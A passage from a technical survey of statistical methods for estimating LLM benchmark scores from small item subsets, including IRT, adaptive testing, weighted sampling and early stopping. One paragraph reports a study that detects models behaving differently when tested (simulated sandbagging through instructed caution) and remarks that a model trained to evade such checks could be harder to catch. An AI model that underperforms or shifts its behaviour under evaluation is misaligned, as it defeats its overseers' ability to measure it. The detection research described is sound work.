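1. Start with a rough estimate of the model's ability.
2. Run the unused item with the most information at that ability.
3. Mark the answer and estimate the ability again.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the standard error is small enough or the budget runs out.

After a right answer the next item is harder, and after a wrong one it is easier. Early on, the ability estimate needs a prior, an assumption about how abilities are spread, because a model that has answered every item correctly so far would otherwise get an infinite estimate.

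The same numbers illustrate how far the theory could reduce the number of items needed. In a large benchmark with equal shares of the three kinds of item, a model of ability 1 has an expected full score of 52.4%. Averaging the results of 45 random items gives a standard error of 7.4 points. If the evaluator knows the difficulties, estimates ability from the same items and converts it to a full score, the error falls to 5.4 points. Using 45 items of difficulty 1 instead lowers it to 4.0 points, and a plain average would need about 156 random items to match that. In this example, knowing the difficulties reduces the error more than choosing the items does, and both gains depend on the Rasch model being right and the difficulties being exact.

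### From ability back to the full score

*tinyBenchmarks* was an early attempt to use the theory to estimate full scores. Polo and colleagues use a two-parameter model in which a language model has several abilities at once:

P(right) = σ(α · θ − β).

Here θ is a list of abilities, α is a list of weights for how much the item depends on each ability, and β is a single number that serves as the item's difficulty. The number of abilities was chosen from 2, 5, 10 and 15 to best predict held-out results.

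They then describe each item by its IRT parameters α and β, group the items with k-means, and run the item nearest each centre. This is close to Anchor Points, which also chooses items by clustering but describes them differently.

The recovery rule relies more heavily on item response theory (IRT). Polo and colleagues' estimator, p-IRT, adds the number of subset items a language model answers correctly to its predicted chances of answering each remaining item correctly, then divides by the total number of items. If a language model gets 62 of 100 items right and IRT predicts an average chance of 55% on the other 900, the estimate is (62 + 495)/1,000 = 55.7%. Polo and colleagues prove that p-IRT approaches the best possible prediction of the full score as the subset grows, assuming that the IRT model is true and the item parameters are known exactly. If the IRT model is wrong, running more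 items does not remove the resulting bias.

To guard against this, a second estimator, gp-IRT, mixes p-IRT with the cluster-weighted average of the subset. The average gets the weight λ = *b*²/(*b*² + *v*), the same formula that Scales++ uses to weight its clustering estimate. Here *b* is the typical error of the IRT predictions on past models and *v* is the variance of the average. This mixture is the best possible if the average has no bias and the IRT prediction has no variance. Neither condition holds exactly, and Polo and colleagues call their choice of λ a heuristic.

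A clustered subset should have a smaller variance than a random one, so the method divides the random sample's variance by 4, a number with especially little support. Suppose the results have a variance of 0.2, the subset has 100 items and *b* is 2 points. For a random sample, *v* is 0.002 and λ is 0.17. After the division, *v* is 0.0005 and λ is 0.44. If the average gives 74% and p-IRT gives 70%, the mixed estimate is 70.7% without the division and 71.8% with it.

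So the best-known IRT method also contains a rule of thumb, which is what Liao and colleagues criticize in other methods. The rule can do only limited damage, because a mixture lies between the two estimates and can't be further from the truth than the worse of them. In the tests, gp-IRT always did at least as well as the average alone.

Those tests covered 395 models on MMLU. With the most recent quarter of the models as targets, 100 items gave estimates off by 1.9 points on average. In a random split, the error stayed below about 4 points for 98 of the 99 targets, and the exception was a model with extremely low accuracy. On 40 models specialised in fields such as biology or finance, subsets chosen by clustering past results did much worse than before, while subsets chosen by clustering IRT parameters did only slightly worse. Polo and colleagues expect larger errors for models that fail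 simple questions but answer complicated ones correctly, and they recommend refitting the parameters regularly on newer models.

Kipnis and colleagues' *metabench* also produces a fixed subset, but it filters items by how informative they are. It keeps an average of 143 items from each of six benchmarks on the Open LLM Leaderboard, in total about 3% of the leaderboard.

### Adaptive tests for language models

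Truong and colleagues built adaptive testing into HELM's software. They fitted the Rasch model to results from 183 language models on more than 78,000 questions in 22 datasets, and published the question difficulties so that others can skip calibration. To check the fit, they hid some of the answers and used the Rasch model to predict which were right. They scored the predictions by *AUC*, the chance that a right answer has a higher predicted probability than a wrong one. The Rasch model scored 0.83, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

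In Truong and colleagues' comparison, knowing the difficulty of each question contributed more to predictive accuracy than knowing the ability of each model. This is unsurprising because there are many more questions than models, but it means that a good AUC is weak evidence that the ability estimates are accurate.

Their published example of the adaptive test uses Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta that they left out of the calibration. Over the first 200 questions from Civil Comments, choosing questions by Fisher information brought the estimated ability closer to its full-data value than choosing them at random did. That full-data value comes from the same Rasch model, so the comparison can't reveal errors in the Rasch model that affect both estimates.

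New questions are hard to calibrate because no model has answered them. Truong and colleagues therefore train a predictor that estimates a question's difficulty from its text. They also train a language model to write questions of a requested difficulty, so that an adaptive test does not run out of suitable items. Li, Tang and colleagues have also proposed adaptive testing as an alternative to fixed benchmarks.

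In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) used adaptive testing to follow models through training, a purpose it seems to suit particularly well. Early checkpoints can solve only the easiest items and late checkpoints need hard ones, so no fixed subset suits the whole run. They fitted a two-parameter item response model to the results of 102 language models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, separately for each of six benchmarks, and then tested 61 to 94 checkpoints from each of six other language models.

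They compared three approaches: the average score on random items, IRT ability estimated from random items, and IRT ability estimated from adaptively chosen items. The table's first measure is how far a checkpoint's estimated rank is from its rank on a different benchmark of the same skill. The second is how much the training curve jumps between checkpoints. Lower is better for both.

| Measure | Items | Random, average score | Random, IRT ability | Adaptive, IRT ability |
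|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank distance | 10 | 20.0 | 14.1 | 10.1 |
| Rank distance | 100 | 16.9 | 10.6 | 8.7 |
| Rank distance | 500 | 9.1 | 8.4 | 8.3 |
| Jumps in the curve | 10 | 29.0 | 18.2 | 10.7 |
| Jumps in the curve | 100 | 19.8 | 17.8 | 6.1 |
| Jumps in the curve | 500 | 10.2 | 10.9 | 4.9 |

With 100 items, the IRT ability accounts for most of the improvement in rank, and the choice of items accounts for most of the improvement in smoothness. Madaan and colleagues had earlier found that IRT-based subsets make training curves noisier, and wrote of a "false promise" of IRT for language models. Hofmann and colleagues confirm the finding for tinyBenchmarks, whose 100 items gave a noisier curve (30.5) than 100 random ones (19.8). They attribute this to the fixed subset, because adaptive selection made the noise much smaller.

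Item response theory models also allow testing to stop early. With a rule to stop once the standard error fell below the typical gap between neighbouring models on the leaderboard, one model needed about 20 items at the start of training and more than 80 midway through.

The adaptive test estimates a model's ability rather than its full benchmark score. It avoids mislabelled questions because they tend to have low discrimination. Its sets of 100 MMLU questions contained 0.01 mislabelled questions on average, compared with 0.75 in random sets. This helps in measuring ability, but the official MMLU score includes the mislabelled questions. Part of the benefit therefore comes from leaving out bad questions, and someone who needs to reproduce the published score would have to predict the model's results on those questions too.

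In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) applied the theory to eight safety benchmarks, which test whether models refuse harmful requests, answer harmless ones that look harmful, and tell the truth. The data cover 192 language models and 5,255 items. The researchers fitted a two-parameter model to each benchmark, then held out a quarter of the language models at a time and tried to recover their scores from short tests.

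Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' random baseline is stronger than most, because they gave the random sets the same mix of benchmarks as the adaptive tests and used the same regression to predict the full score. With ten items, adaptive tests had 18% to 34% less error than random ones on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard. By 50 items, random sets had matched or beaten them on five of the eight benchmarks. The reported cost reduction of 97% to 99% for the ten-item tests is relative to running the full benchmarks. The saving over random sampling is smaller. On a composite of all eight benchmarks, 25 adaptive items did as well as about 55 random ones, a saving of about half.

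Unlike an average score, item response theory can also detect an improbable pattern of answers, such as a language model failing easy items while passing hard ones, even when the total looks normal. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used this to look for models that behave differently when they are under test. They instructed models to be as cautious as possible, either on every item or only in certain cases. At a threshold that wrongly flags 10% of honest models, the pattern check caught 90% of the runs where the caution applied only to the model's weakest category, but 35% of those where it applied everywhere. Comparing the model's ability with an earlier estimate caught 84% of the runs where it applied everywhere. A model trained by its developer to evade such checks might be much harder to catch.

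### LEGO-IRT

Liao and colleagues extend the theory to cases that the standard models don't cover. Summaries and translations usually get a score between 0 and 1 instead of right or wrong, so LEGO-IRT assumes that the log-odds of the score follow a normal distribution:

ln(*Y*/(1 − *Y*)) ~ Normal(*a*θ − *b*, *s*²),

where *s* measures how noisy the scoring of that item is. To combine several benchmarks, LEGO-IRT splits a model's ability into a general part and an adjustment for each benchmark. It learns how the adjustments are related, so a model's results on one English benchmark can improve the estimate of its ability on another.

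The LEGO-IRT study tested 70 models on 8,918 items from five benchmarks. For the stability tests, it treated five models as new, calibrated the items on the other 65, and scored the new models on random subsets of 100 items from a summarisation benchmark (XSUM) and a translation benchmark (WMT20). On XSUM, the estimated rank of Gemini 2.5 Pro was off by 1.2 places on average with LEGO-IRT, against 8.4 with plain averages. On both benchmarks, LEGO-IRT had the smaller error for all but the weakest of the five models, though most of the differences on WMT20 were less than one place.

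LEGO-IRT's headline claim that 3% of the items is enough refers to 50 items, the point at which the prediction error on XSUM stopped falling. The 3% does not include the 65 full runs used for calibration. Because LEGO-IRT chooses its subsets at random, it provides a foundation only for the recovery rule. Liao and colleagues did not test combining it with Fisher information.

They also compared the general ability with rankings from LMArena, where people vote on models' answers. Over 40 models, the rank correlation was 0.836, compared with 0.812 for the best single benchmark average. The difference is encouraging, but too small to be conclusive with 40 models.

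### Do language models fit the theory?

IRT's guarantees hold if its assumptions are met. The theory came from exams taken by thousands of people, and language models differ from human test-takers in several ways.

IRT assumes *local independence*, meaning that once a model's ability is known, getting one item right does not change its chance of getting another right. Ten questions about the same passage violate this assumption, because a model that misreads the passage may get all ten wrong. If items come in groups of five that always succeed or fail together, 50 items carry only as much information as ten independent ones, and the true standard error is 2.2 times the one the formula gives. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) recommends IRT but warns that this assumption can be more problematic for some AI benchmarks. *CalibratedRubric*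 (2026), which scores several criteria on the same answer, lists the assumption as a limitation.

Grouping related responses when calculating the errors is a partial remedy. Takayama and Shimizu allow for any dependence among one model's answers when they calculate the errors in item parameters, and for any dependence among the models' answers to one item when they calculate the errors in abilities. They note that this does not help when benchmark items depend on one another or when the models are related. An evaluator who knows which questions share a passage could treat each passage as a single item with a partial score.

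The Rasch and two-parameter models also usually assume a single ability. Results on the safety benchmarks clearly contradict this. One common factor explained 47% of the differences between language models, and three explained 77%. Language models that did well at refusing harmful requests also tended to do badly on OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless ones. A single safety ability would therefore be close to meaningless for these benchmarks.

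The assumption of a single ability holds up better for knowledge and reasoning. *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (2026) hypothesizes that language models may have something close to one ability because they all learned by predicting internet text. Truong and colleagues got an AUC of 0.83 with one ability per model across all 22 datasets, and 0.87 with a separate ability for each dataset. Hofmann and colleagues found that one ability per benchmark worked better than either multidimensional models or a single ability across all six benchmarks.

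Assuming one ability per benchmark seems a sensible default, but it can bias scores in adaptive tests. If a benchmark mixes algebra and history and the algebra items have the highest discrimination, the test will keep picking algebra. A model that is good at algebra and poor at history will then score too high, and running more items may not correct this until the algebra items run out. Fixed quotas for each subject would prevent this, but the same number of items would provide somewhat less information.

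The most serious difficulty, I think most users of these methods would agree, is the small number of models.

The precision of an item's difficulty estimate depends on how many models answered the item. Under the Rasch model, each response contributes at most 0.25 to the information about difficulty, so with 100 models the standard error is at least 0.2. If each model had a 95% chance of answering correctly, it would be about 0.46. If the 100 models are really ten families of ten near-copies, they count as about ten models, and the standard error is at least 0.63. *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026) reports from synthetic data that adding items improves ability estimates but hardly improves estimates of the item parameters. Querying the same model repeatedly does not help much either, because it adds no new test-takers, as Takayama and Shimizu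 note.

Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, tested how much this matters. They simulated response matrices under three IRT models, using item parameters and ability distributions from six widely used benchmarks, so they knew the true values. Across 18,000 conditions, they ran four estimation tools from recent benchmark studies on the simulated data: marginal maximum likelihood, Markov chain Monte Carlo (which Liao and colleagues and Hofmann and colleagues use), variational inference (which Polo and colleagues use) and a neural network. The classical tools can become infeasible on large benchmarks. The scalable tools can give unreliable item parameters and rankings when there are few language models or their abilities don't follow a normal distribution.

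An IRT model generated the data in these simulations, so they measure how well the tools recover the parameters when the theory is true. Real answers involve shared passages and multiple abilities, which can only make recovery harder.

Errors in the item parameters harm item selection more than score prediction. When p-IRT adds up predictions for thousands of items, overestimated and underestimated difficulties largely cancel. But choosing the items with the highest estimated discrimination also picks out those whose discrimination is most overestimated. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues measured this by splitting their models in half, picking the 25 most discriminating items in one half and refitting them in the other. The selected items kept 28% of their apparent discrimination on AdvBench and 38% on HarmBench. The estimate can even be infinite if an item perfectly divides the calibration models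 into weak ones that fail and strong ones that pass.

To remedy this, they add priors that pull extreme values towards ordinary ones, which raised the figures to 68% and 76%. Truong and colleagues instead drop the discrimination parameter. On their data, the two- and three-parameter models did no better than the Rasch model, which they attribute to the limited number of language models. But on all eight safety benchmarks, statistical tests rejected the Rasch model's assumption that items discriminate equally, so that model is not always a safe choice.

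Takayama and Shimizu try to get more information from each model by using the probability it gives to the correct option, where available, instead of only whether its answer is right. In their simulations, adding models with these probabilities improved the item parameter estimates more than adding models with only right-or-wrong results. However, many commercial models don't provide these probabilities, and a model that reasons before answering has no single probability to use.

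IRT scoring treats the item parameters as exact, so the error ranges it reports leave out any error in those parameters. The standard error of 0.3 in the earlier example reflects only chance variation in the 45 answers. If the calibration models came mostly from a few families with the same weaknesses, the estimated difficulties of the chosen items might all be 0.3 too high. The new model's ability estimate would then also be 0.3 too high, and adding more items with the same error would narrow the reported range without correcting the estimate.

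## Random sampling with known probabilities as the foundation

Error ranges from item response theory are only as reliable as the theory and its fitted difficulties. Survey statisticians instead calculate error ranges from each person's known chance of being in the sample. Pollsters know these chances because they draw the sample themselves, so they need no theory of how voters make up their minds. An evaluator is better placed than a pollster because the benchmark is a complete list of items and every sampled item can be tested.

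This approach works for any fixed pattern of right and wrong answers, including the worst-case patterns for which a fixed subset gives a wrong estimate. The only uncertainty comes from randomly drawing the questions, and the evaluator sets the probabilities. Past results still help the evaluator decide which questions to draw more often and predict the model's results on the rest. If past results are misleading, the estimate is less precise but still correct on average.

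### Weighting each item by its chance

Suppose a benchmark has 200 items labelled hard and 800 labelled easy, and the evaluator draws 50 at random from each group. The model gets 20 of the hard ones and 45 of the easy ones right. The plain average is 65%, which is too low because hard items make up half the sample but only a fifth of the benchmark. Each hard item had a 1 in 4 chance of selection, so each one sampled represents four items. Each easy item had a 1 in 16 chance, so each one sampled represents 16. The weighted estimate is (20 × 4 + 45 × 16)/1,000 = 80%.

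This is *inverse-probability weighting*, which survey statisticians also know as the Horvitz–Thompson estimator. If πᵢ is the chance that item *i* ends up in the subset *S*, and *y*ᵢ is the model's result on it, then

estimate = (1/*N*) Σᵢ∈*S* *y*ᵢ/πᵢ.

Item *i* adds *y*ᵢ/πᵢ to the sum with probability πᵢ and nothing otherwise, so on average it adds *y*ᵢ. Averaged over all possible draws, the estimate therefore equals the full score. This holds for any model, even if the labels "hard" and "easy" are wrong.

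The argument requires every πᵢ to be above zero. A method that always runs the same 100 items gives every other item no chance of selection, and no weighting can correct for that. Very small chances also make the estimate unstable. On a benchmark of 1,000 items, an item with a 1 in 500 chance of selection has a weight of 500, so a single correct answer on it adds 50 percentage points to the estimate.

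In *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation*, Fogliato, Patil and colleagues apply this theory to image classifiers, for which the expensive step is labelling the images by hand. They show that sampling from groups in proportion to their size never gives a larger expected squared error than a simple random sample, and that the best groups come from k-means clustering on accurate predictions of the model's results. For one classifier, sampling at random within clusters reduced the number of labels needed by a factor of about ten on one dataset and about five on another, but saved none on a third. Anchor Points also uses clusters, but it runs one chosen representative from each. Drawing at random within the same clusters would give an unbiased estimate.

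### Predicting everything, then correcting

Weighting alone makes no use of guesses about the items left out. The *difference estimator* starts from a prediction *p*ᵢ for every item in the benchmark and corrects their average with the errors on the sampled items:

estimate = (1/*N*) Σᵢ *p*ᵢ + (1/*N*) Σᵢ∈*S* (*y*ᵢ − *p*ᵢ)/πᵢ.

Suppose the model's predicted score is 74% on the whole benchmark and 76% on a simple random sample of 100 items, but it actually scores 71% on the sample. The prediction was five points too high on the sample, so the estimate for the whole benchmark is 74 − 5 = 69%. Subtracting two points from the observed 71% gives the same result, because the sampled items were two points easier than average according to the predictions.

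A useless predictor doesn't make the estimate worse. For example, if it gave every item a 20% chance, the estimate would still be 20 + (71 − 20) = 71%, the plain average.

The same construction is also called augmented inverse-probability weighting (AIPW), and it is the simple estimator from Zhang, Dorner and Hardt that Wu and colleagues exempted from their criticism. *Prediction-powered inference* is a closely related method in which a cheap automatic judge marks thousands of answers, experts mark a few, and the experts' marks correct the judge's average. According to *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026), this helps only if the corrected results vary less than the experts' marks alone.

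The possible gain is easy to calculate in an idealised case. Suppose an evaluator knows that a model has a 50% chance of solving each item in one half of a benchmark and a 95% chance in the other half. The model's expected score is 72.5%.

| Method | Variance per draw | Standard error, 100 draws | Plain random draws needed to match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.199 | 4.5 points | 100 |
| Corrected by prediction | 0.149 | 3.9 points | 134 |
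| Corrected, with uneven sampling | 0.129 | 3.6 points | 155 |

The plain average has a variance of 0.725 × 0.275 = 0.199. The correction removes the part caused by drawing too many items from one half, leaving the average of *p*(1 − *p*) over the items, (0.25 + 0.0475)/2 = 0.149.

Uneven sampling reduces the variance further because outcomes in the 95% half are more predictable. An item drawn with probability *q* adds an amount proportional to *p*(1 − *p*)/*q* to the variance. Wu and colleagues prove that the total is smallest when *q* is proportional to √(*p*(1 − *p*)). That square root is 0.5 in the uncertain half and 0.218 in the 95% half, so about 70 of 100 draws go to the uncertain half, and the variance is ((0.5 + 0.218)/2)² = 0.129.

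In the same example, bad information makes the estimate less precise. If the evaluator mixed up the predictions for the two halves and sampled evenly, the variance would be 0.351, and it would take 176 items to match the precision of a plain average of 100. If the predictions were right but the sampling probabilities were swapped, the variance would be 0.223, which is also worse than a plain average. Fogliato and colleagues give the same warning about sampling by estimated variance. In both cases the estimate would still be unbiased, and with a reasonably large sample the evaluator would see the loss of precision as a wider interval around the estimate.

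Eyre and Madras (2025), in *Regression for the Mean*, raise a different objection, which concerns very small samples. PPI++, a popular version of prediction-powered inference, uses a factor λ to set how much the predictor affects the estimate. In the example with the 74% prediction, the estimate becomes 71 + λ × (74 − 76), where λ = 1 applies the full correction and λ = 0 ignores the predictor. PPI++ estimates λ from the same marked answers that it uses for the correction, and Eyre and Madras find that it can do worse than the plain average when there are few of them. They explain this by comparing it to fitting a straight line by least squares, which is also unreliable with few points, and they propose two variants based on more stable kinds of regression.

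A textbook result for normally distributed data shows roughly how many marked answers the correction needs. When the slope is estimated from *n* marked answers and the unmarked pool is very large, the correction helps only if the predictor explains more than 1/(*n* − 2) of the variance. This threshold is a third with five answers, an eighth with ten, and about 1% with 100. The predictions in the idealised example explain about a quarter of the variance, so they would help with ten answers and hurt with five. The objection therefore matters when a medical expert marks a dozen long reports, but much less for a subset of 100 multiple-choice questions.

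### Active testing

Machine learning researchers came to this problem from active learning, which involves choosing which training examples to label. In *Active Testing*, Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021) asked whether one could choose test examples in a similar way when labels are expensive. The obvious method, labelling the examples on which the model is least certain, makes the model look worse than it is because these examples tend to be harder than average. The effect is stronger for overconfident models.

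Their solution is to draw each example at random with uneven probabilities and correct with weights. For the *m*-th of *M* draws from *N* examples, the weight is

*v* = 1 + (*N* − *M*)/(*N* − *m*) × (1/((*N* − *m* + 1) × *q*) − 1),

where *q* is the probability with which the evaluator drew that example from those remaining. With 100 draws from 1,000 examples, an example drawn first at the ordinary probability of 0.001 has a weight of 1. At twice that probability the weight is 0.55, and at half of it 1.90. The formula allows for drawing without replacement, so if the evaluator labels everything, all weights are 1 and the result is exact.

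The goal is to estimate the model's average *loss*, a measure of how wrong its answers are. Ideally, each example would be drawn with probability proportional to its loss. Dividing any example's loss by its probability would then give the same number, so a single draw would be enough to calculate the exact average. Nobody knows the losses in advance, so Kossen and colleagues use a second model, the *surrogate*, to predict the right labels, and estimate the loss from how much the two models disagree. They recommend a surrogate of a different type from the tested model, because a copy would never disagree with it.

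Active testing differs from the square-root rule in the idealised example. It often draws questions that a model will certainly fail, because their loss is high. With a correction by prediction, there is little reason to draw these questions, because the prediction already accounts for the failure.

Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, reduced the method's computation enough to make it practical for language models. The original version retrained the surrogate as new labels arrived. They instead put a few labelled examples into the surrogate's prompt once and left it unchanged. The surrogate could also be much smaller than the target. In one case, a model with 7 billion parameters guided the testing of one with 70 billion.

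Active testing typically had 32% lower estimation error than random sampling across four text classification datasets, four target configurations and budgets of up to 400 labels. Berrada and colleagues measure performance by squared error, and if the 32% refers to that, random sampling would need about 1.5 times as many labels to match active testing. On MMLU, which is harder for the surrogates, active testing still did better in most settings, but not in the hardest one.

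The experiments also included an estimator that uses the surrogate to fill in the missing labels and averages the resulting losses, instead of using the surrogate to choose the sample. With the same low-compute surrogates, it did well in one setting but much worse than the weighted estimate in the others, because errors in the surrogate carried directly into the result.

Mislabelled data caused the one conspicuous failure. The 70-billion-parameter surrogate did badly on a set of film reviews, and 75% of the 45 reviews with the highest losses had the wrong label. A good surrogate predicts a low loss on such a review, so the review is seldom sampled. When it is sampled, its very large loss gets a very large weight. Removing the suspicious reviews solved the problem.

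Most of this work reduces the number of labels needed, not the number of model runs. Berrada and colleagues also tested the case that matters for existing benchmarks, where the labels are known and running the target is expensive. They sampled items according to the surrogate's loss on the known answers, which beat random sampling on three of four datasets and roughly matched it on the fourth. They also estimated the accuracy of a single run by resampling its weighted losses, but this method has no theoretical guarantee. Their approximate 95% intervals for the size of the error contained the actual error size 88% of the time.

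### Factorized Active Querying

Wu and colleagues designed Factorized Active Querying (FAQ) for benchmarks. It learns from a response matrix and combines prediction, uneven sampling and correction.

The predictor is a *factor model*. It gives every past model *i* a list of numbers *u*ᵢ and every question *j* a list *v*ⱼ of the same length, and sets the chance of a right answer to

P(right) = σ(*u*ᵢ · *v*ⱼ),

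where σ is the same S-shaped function as in the Rasch model. If *u* is (2, 0.5) and *v* is (1, −1), the product is 1.5 and the chance is 82%. In the main experiments Wu and colleagues considered lists of 8 to 64 numbers and chose the length by testing predictions on hidden cells. This is close to the multidimensional model in tinyBenchmarks, but FAQ needs it only as a source of guesses.

The questions keep their lists when a new model arrives. The new model starts with the average list of the past models, and the evaluation repeats four steps:

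1. Predict the model's chance of a right answer on every question.
2. Give each question a probability of selection and draw one.
3. Run the model on it and calculate a corrected estimate of the full score.
4. Update the model's list of numbers in light of the answer.

The corrected estimate in round *t* is

φₜ = (average prediction over all *N* questions) + (*z* − *p*)/(*N* × *q*),

where *z* is the result on the question, *p* its predicted chance and *q* its probability of selection. Take a benchmark of 10,000 questions with an average prediction of 62%, and a drawn question with *p* = 0.8 and twice the ordinary probability of selection. If the model gets it right, φ is 62 + 20/2 = 72%. If it gets it wrong, φ is 62 − 80/2 = 22%. A single φ is nearly worthless, but the final estimate is the average of all of them.

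FAQ's selection probabilities at first favour questions whose answers should most improve its prediction of the overall score (active learning). Later they move towards the square-root rule, with current predictions in place of the unknown true chances. FAQ also keeps the early probabilities fairly even, while it has few answers from the model, and reserves a share, often 5%, for sampling all questions equally. With a 5% share, each question's probability is at least a twentieth of what it would be under equal sampling, so no correction is more than 20 times its size under equal sampling.

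Wu and colleagues prove that the estimate is unbiased at every budget. In any round, FAQ draws question *j* with probability *q* and divides that question's correction by *q*. The two factors cancel, so the expected correction equals the gap between the true score and the average prediction. This holds however much earlier answers influence the predictions and probabilities, as long as FAQ fixes both before the next draw.

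The other half of the theorem is about the interval, which is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 × *s*/√*n*, where *s* is calculated from the observed corrections. Its coverage approaches 95% as the number of questions grows, provided that the variance stabilizes and no single draw dominates the sum. Neither condition requires the factor model to be true.

Wu and colleagues sorted about 4,400 models by release date, learned from the older half, and evaluated each model in the newer half 100 times. They used MMLU-Pro, which has 12,032 questions, and a combination of five other benchmarks with 9,574. They measured *effective sample size*, the number of uniformly drawn questions that would give an equally narrow interval. With a full response matrix, FAQ's effective sample size was four to five times the number of questions it actually used. On MMLU-Pro, 1,500 questions chosen by FAQ gave an interval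 as narrow as 7,515 uniformly drawn questions would.

The gain over the strongest alternative that also uses past results was 1.8 to 2.4 times. This comparison favours the alternatives, because Wu and colleagues picked the best one for each budget after seeing the results. It also seems more reliable than the comparison with uniform sampling. They describe uniform sampling as including each question independently with the same probability, then dividing the number of right answers by the planned number of questions instead of the number actually run. For a model with a true score of 40%, this estimate has about 1.7 times the variance of one from an ordinary random sample. If their calculations follow that formula, a fivefold gain over uniform sampling for such a model is only about a threefold gain over an ordinary random sample.

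Coverage was close to 95% throughout, falling short by less than a percentage point at the smallest budgets. In a check at a budget of 7.5% of the questions, coverage did not vary systematically with a model's release date or accuracy. This consistency is the main advantage over a record of past errors, which might be accurate for the pool of models as a whole but not for one developer's models.

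The gain depends on the historical data available. FAQ stayed well ahead of the alternatives when 12% to 42% of the matrix was available, but with 0.1% it had only a small lead, which vanished at the two largest budgets. For a cold start on GPQA, Wu and colleagues gave each question the average numbers of the eight MMLU-Pro questions with the most similar text. The effective sample size was at most 1.32 times that of uniform sampling. This was not entirely a cold start, because they tuned the sampling settings on 443 other models that they assumed were available to answer GPQA questions.

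FAQ draws with replacement, so it can pick the same question more than once. Even with equal probabilities, 3,000 draws from MMLU-Pro would include about 345 repeats, and 12,032 draws, as many as the benchmark has questions, would not give the exact score. When Wu and colleagues excluded questions already used, coverage fell well below 95% at moderate and large budgets because the probabilities in the formula no longer matched the actual sampling probabilities. At larger budgets, an older method that goes through the questions in a fixed order and decides whether to run each one gave narrower intervals than FAQ with the same factor model. FAQ also chooses one question at a time, which is slow for agents, and handles only right-or-wrong results.

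The coverage guarantee is also only approximate for any finite number of questions, because the simple interval that avoids the approximation is far too wide to be useful.

### Stopping when the answer is clear

All these intervals assume that the evaluator fixes the number of items in advance. Evaluators would like to look at the results along the way and stop once they are clear, but each look increases the risk that chance variation will mislead them. With ordinary 95% intervals and five evenly spaced looks, the probability that at least one interval misses the true value is about 14%, and with ten looks it is about 19%.

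Clinical trials have the same problem, since doctors want to end a trial early if a drug clearly works. One standard remedy, Pocock's, uses the same stricter threshold every time the data are checked. With five checks, the intervals extend 2.41 standard errors either way instead of the 1.96 used for a single check, so they are 23% wider.

Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*, apply this to 206 models that answer questions about images, on a benchmark with about 14,400 items. An evaluator can stop when the interval is narrow enough, the score is clearly above or below a threshold, one model is clearly better than another, two models are close enough to count as equal, or more items would hardly help. Stopping at ±2.5 points took 20% of the items, stopping at ±2 took about 30%, and stopping at ±1.5 took about half.

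Running the full benchmark still leaves an interval of roughly ±1.35 points, because Arviv and colleagues treat the items as a sample from a wider population. Much of this uncertainty comes from small datasets, since the overall score weights every dataset equally regardless of size. FAQ instead estimates the score on the benchmark itself, which a complete run would determine exactly.

Early stopping saves the most items when two models' scores are far apart. Among 1,000 pairs of models from the top 50, those more than two points apart usually needed no more than 40% of the items, while those less than 1.2 points apart typically needed all of them. A fixed sample of 1,200 items separated 55% of the pairs, and the sequential method separated 76%. Arviv and colleagues don't correct for the number of pairs, so the 95% confidence applies to each comparison separately, and a leaderboard built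 from many comparisons would probably contain some mistakes.

Cer-Eval, from Wang and colleagues, aims at an interval that is valid at every look and at any sample size. They call a procedure certified if, with a chosen probability such as 95%, it finishes within a stated number of items and none of its intervals along the way misses the truth. If the only assumption about the scores is that they lie between 0 and 1, the number of items needed for an error of ε grows in proportion to

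(ln(1/δ) + ln ln(1/ε))/ε²,

where δ is the permitted failure probability, 0.05 for 95% confidence. They prove that no method can improve on this growth rate without further assumptions. The double logarithm is the price of unlimited looks, and it is small. It rises only from 1.5 to 1.7 when ε falls from 0.01 to 0.005.

To do better for a particular model, Cer-Eval divides the items into groups within which the model's scores vary little. It proceeds as follows:

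1. Run the model on some initial items.
2. Group the items already run by score, and put every other item in the group of its nearest neighbour in a text embedding.
3. Calculate an interval for each group and combine them.
4. Stop if the combined interval is narrow enough, and otherwise run an item from the group where it would narrow the interval most.

The theorem about the savings assumes that a suitable division of the items exists beforehand and that the items are independent draws from one population. Cer-Eval learns its division from the results during testing, so the evidence for that version is experimental. In tests with GPT-4o and three smaller models, all of its 95% intervals contained the benchmark average, but intervals that always do so are wider than 95% confidence requires.

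The reported savings of 20% to 40% are compared with running the full benchmark. On MMLU and MATH, a benchmark of mathematics problems, Cer-Eval used 30% to 40% fewer items at an error 1.5 times that of the full benchmark. By the formula that Wang and colleagues use for the full run, error is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, so a random sample fixed in advance could reach the same error with 1/1.5², or 44%, of the items. Cer-Eval is therefore useful mainly to evaluators who don't know beforehand what precision they need, since those who do are better off with the fixed random sample.

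*Confidence sequences* also allow unlimited looks at the results. They are series of intervals that, with 95% probability, all contain the true score. Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, build them for FAQ's setting, partly by a method that resembles gambling. For every possible score, an imaginary gambler starts with one dollar and bets against that score, at odds that would be fair if it were true. The gambler betting against the true score can't expect to gain, and has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 dollars. The 95% interval at any moment therefore contains every score whose gambler has not yet reached 20 dollars.

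For example, a simple bet to test a candidate score of 50% multiplies the money by 1.5 after each right answer and by 0.5 after each wrong one. Eight right answers in a row turn $1 into about $25.60, which rules out 50%. This method is valid at any sample size and needs no normal approximation.

*Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026) extends the idea to leaderboards on which all models run the same items. In its experiments, ordinary confidence intervals for ranks were not reliable when results were checked repeatedly, but the confidence sequences were. Running 6.2% of a full MMLU evaluation was enough to determine whether each model was in the top three.

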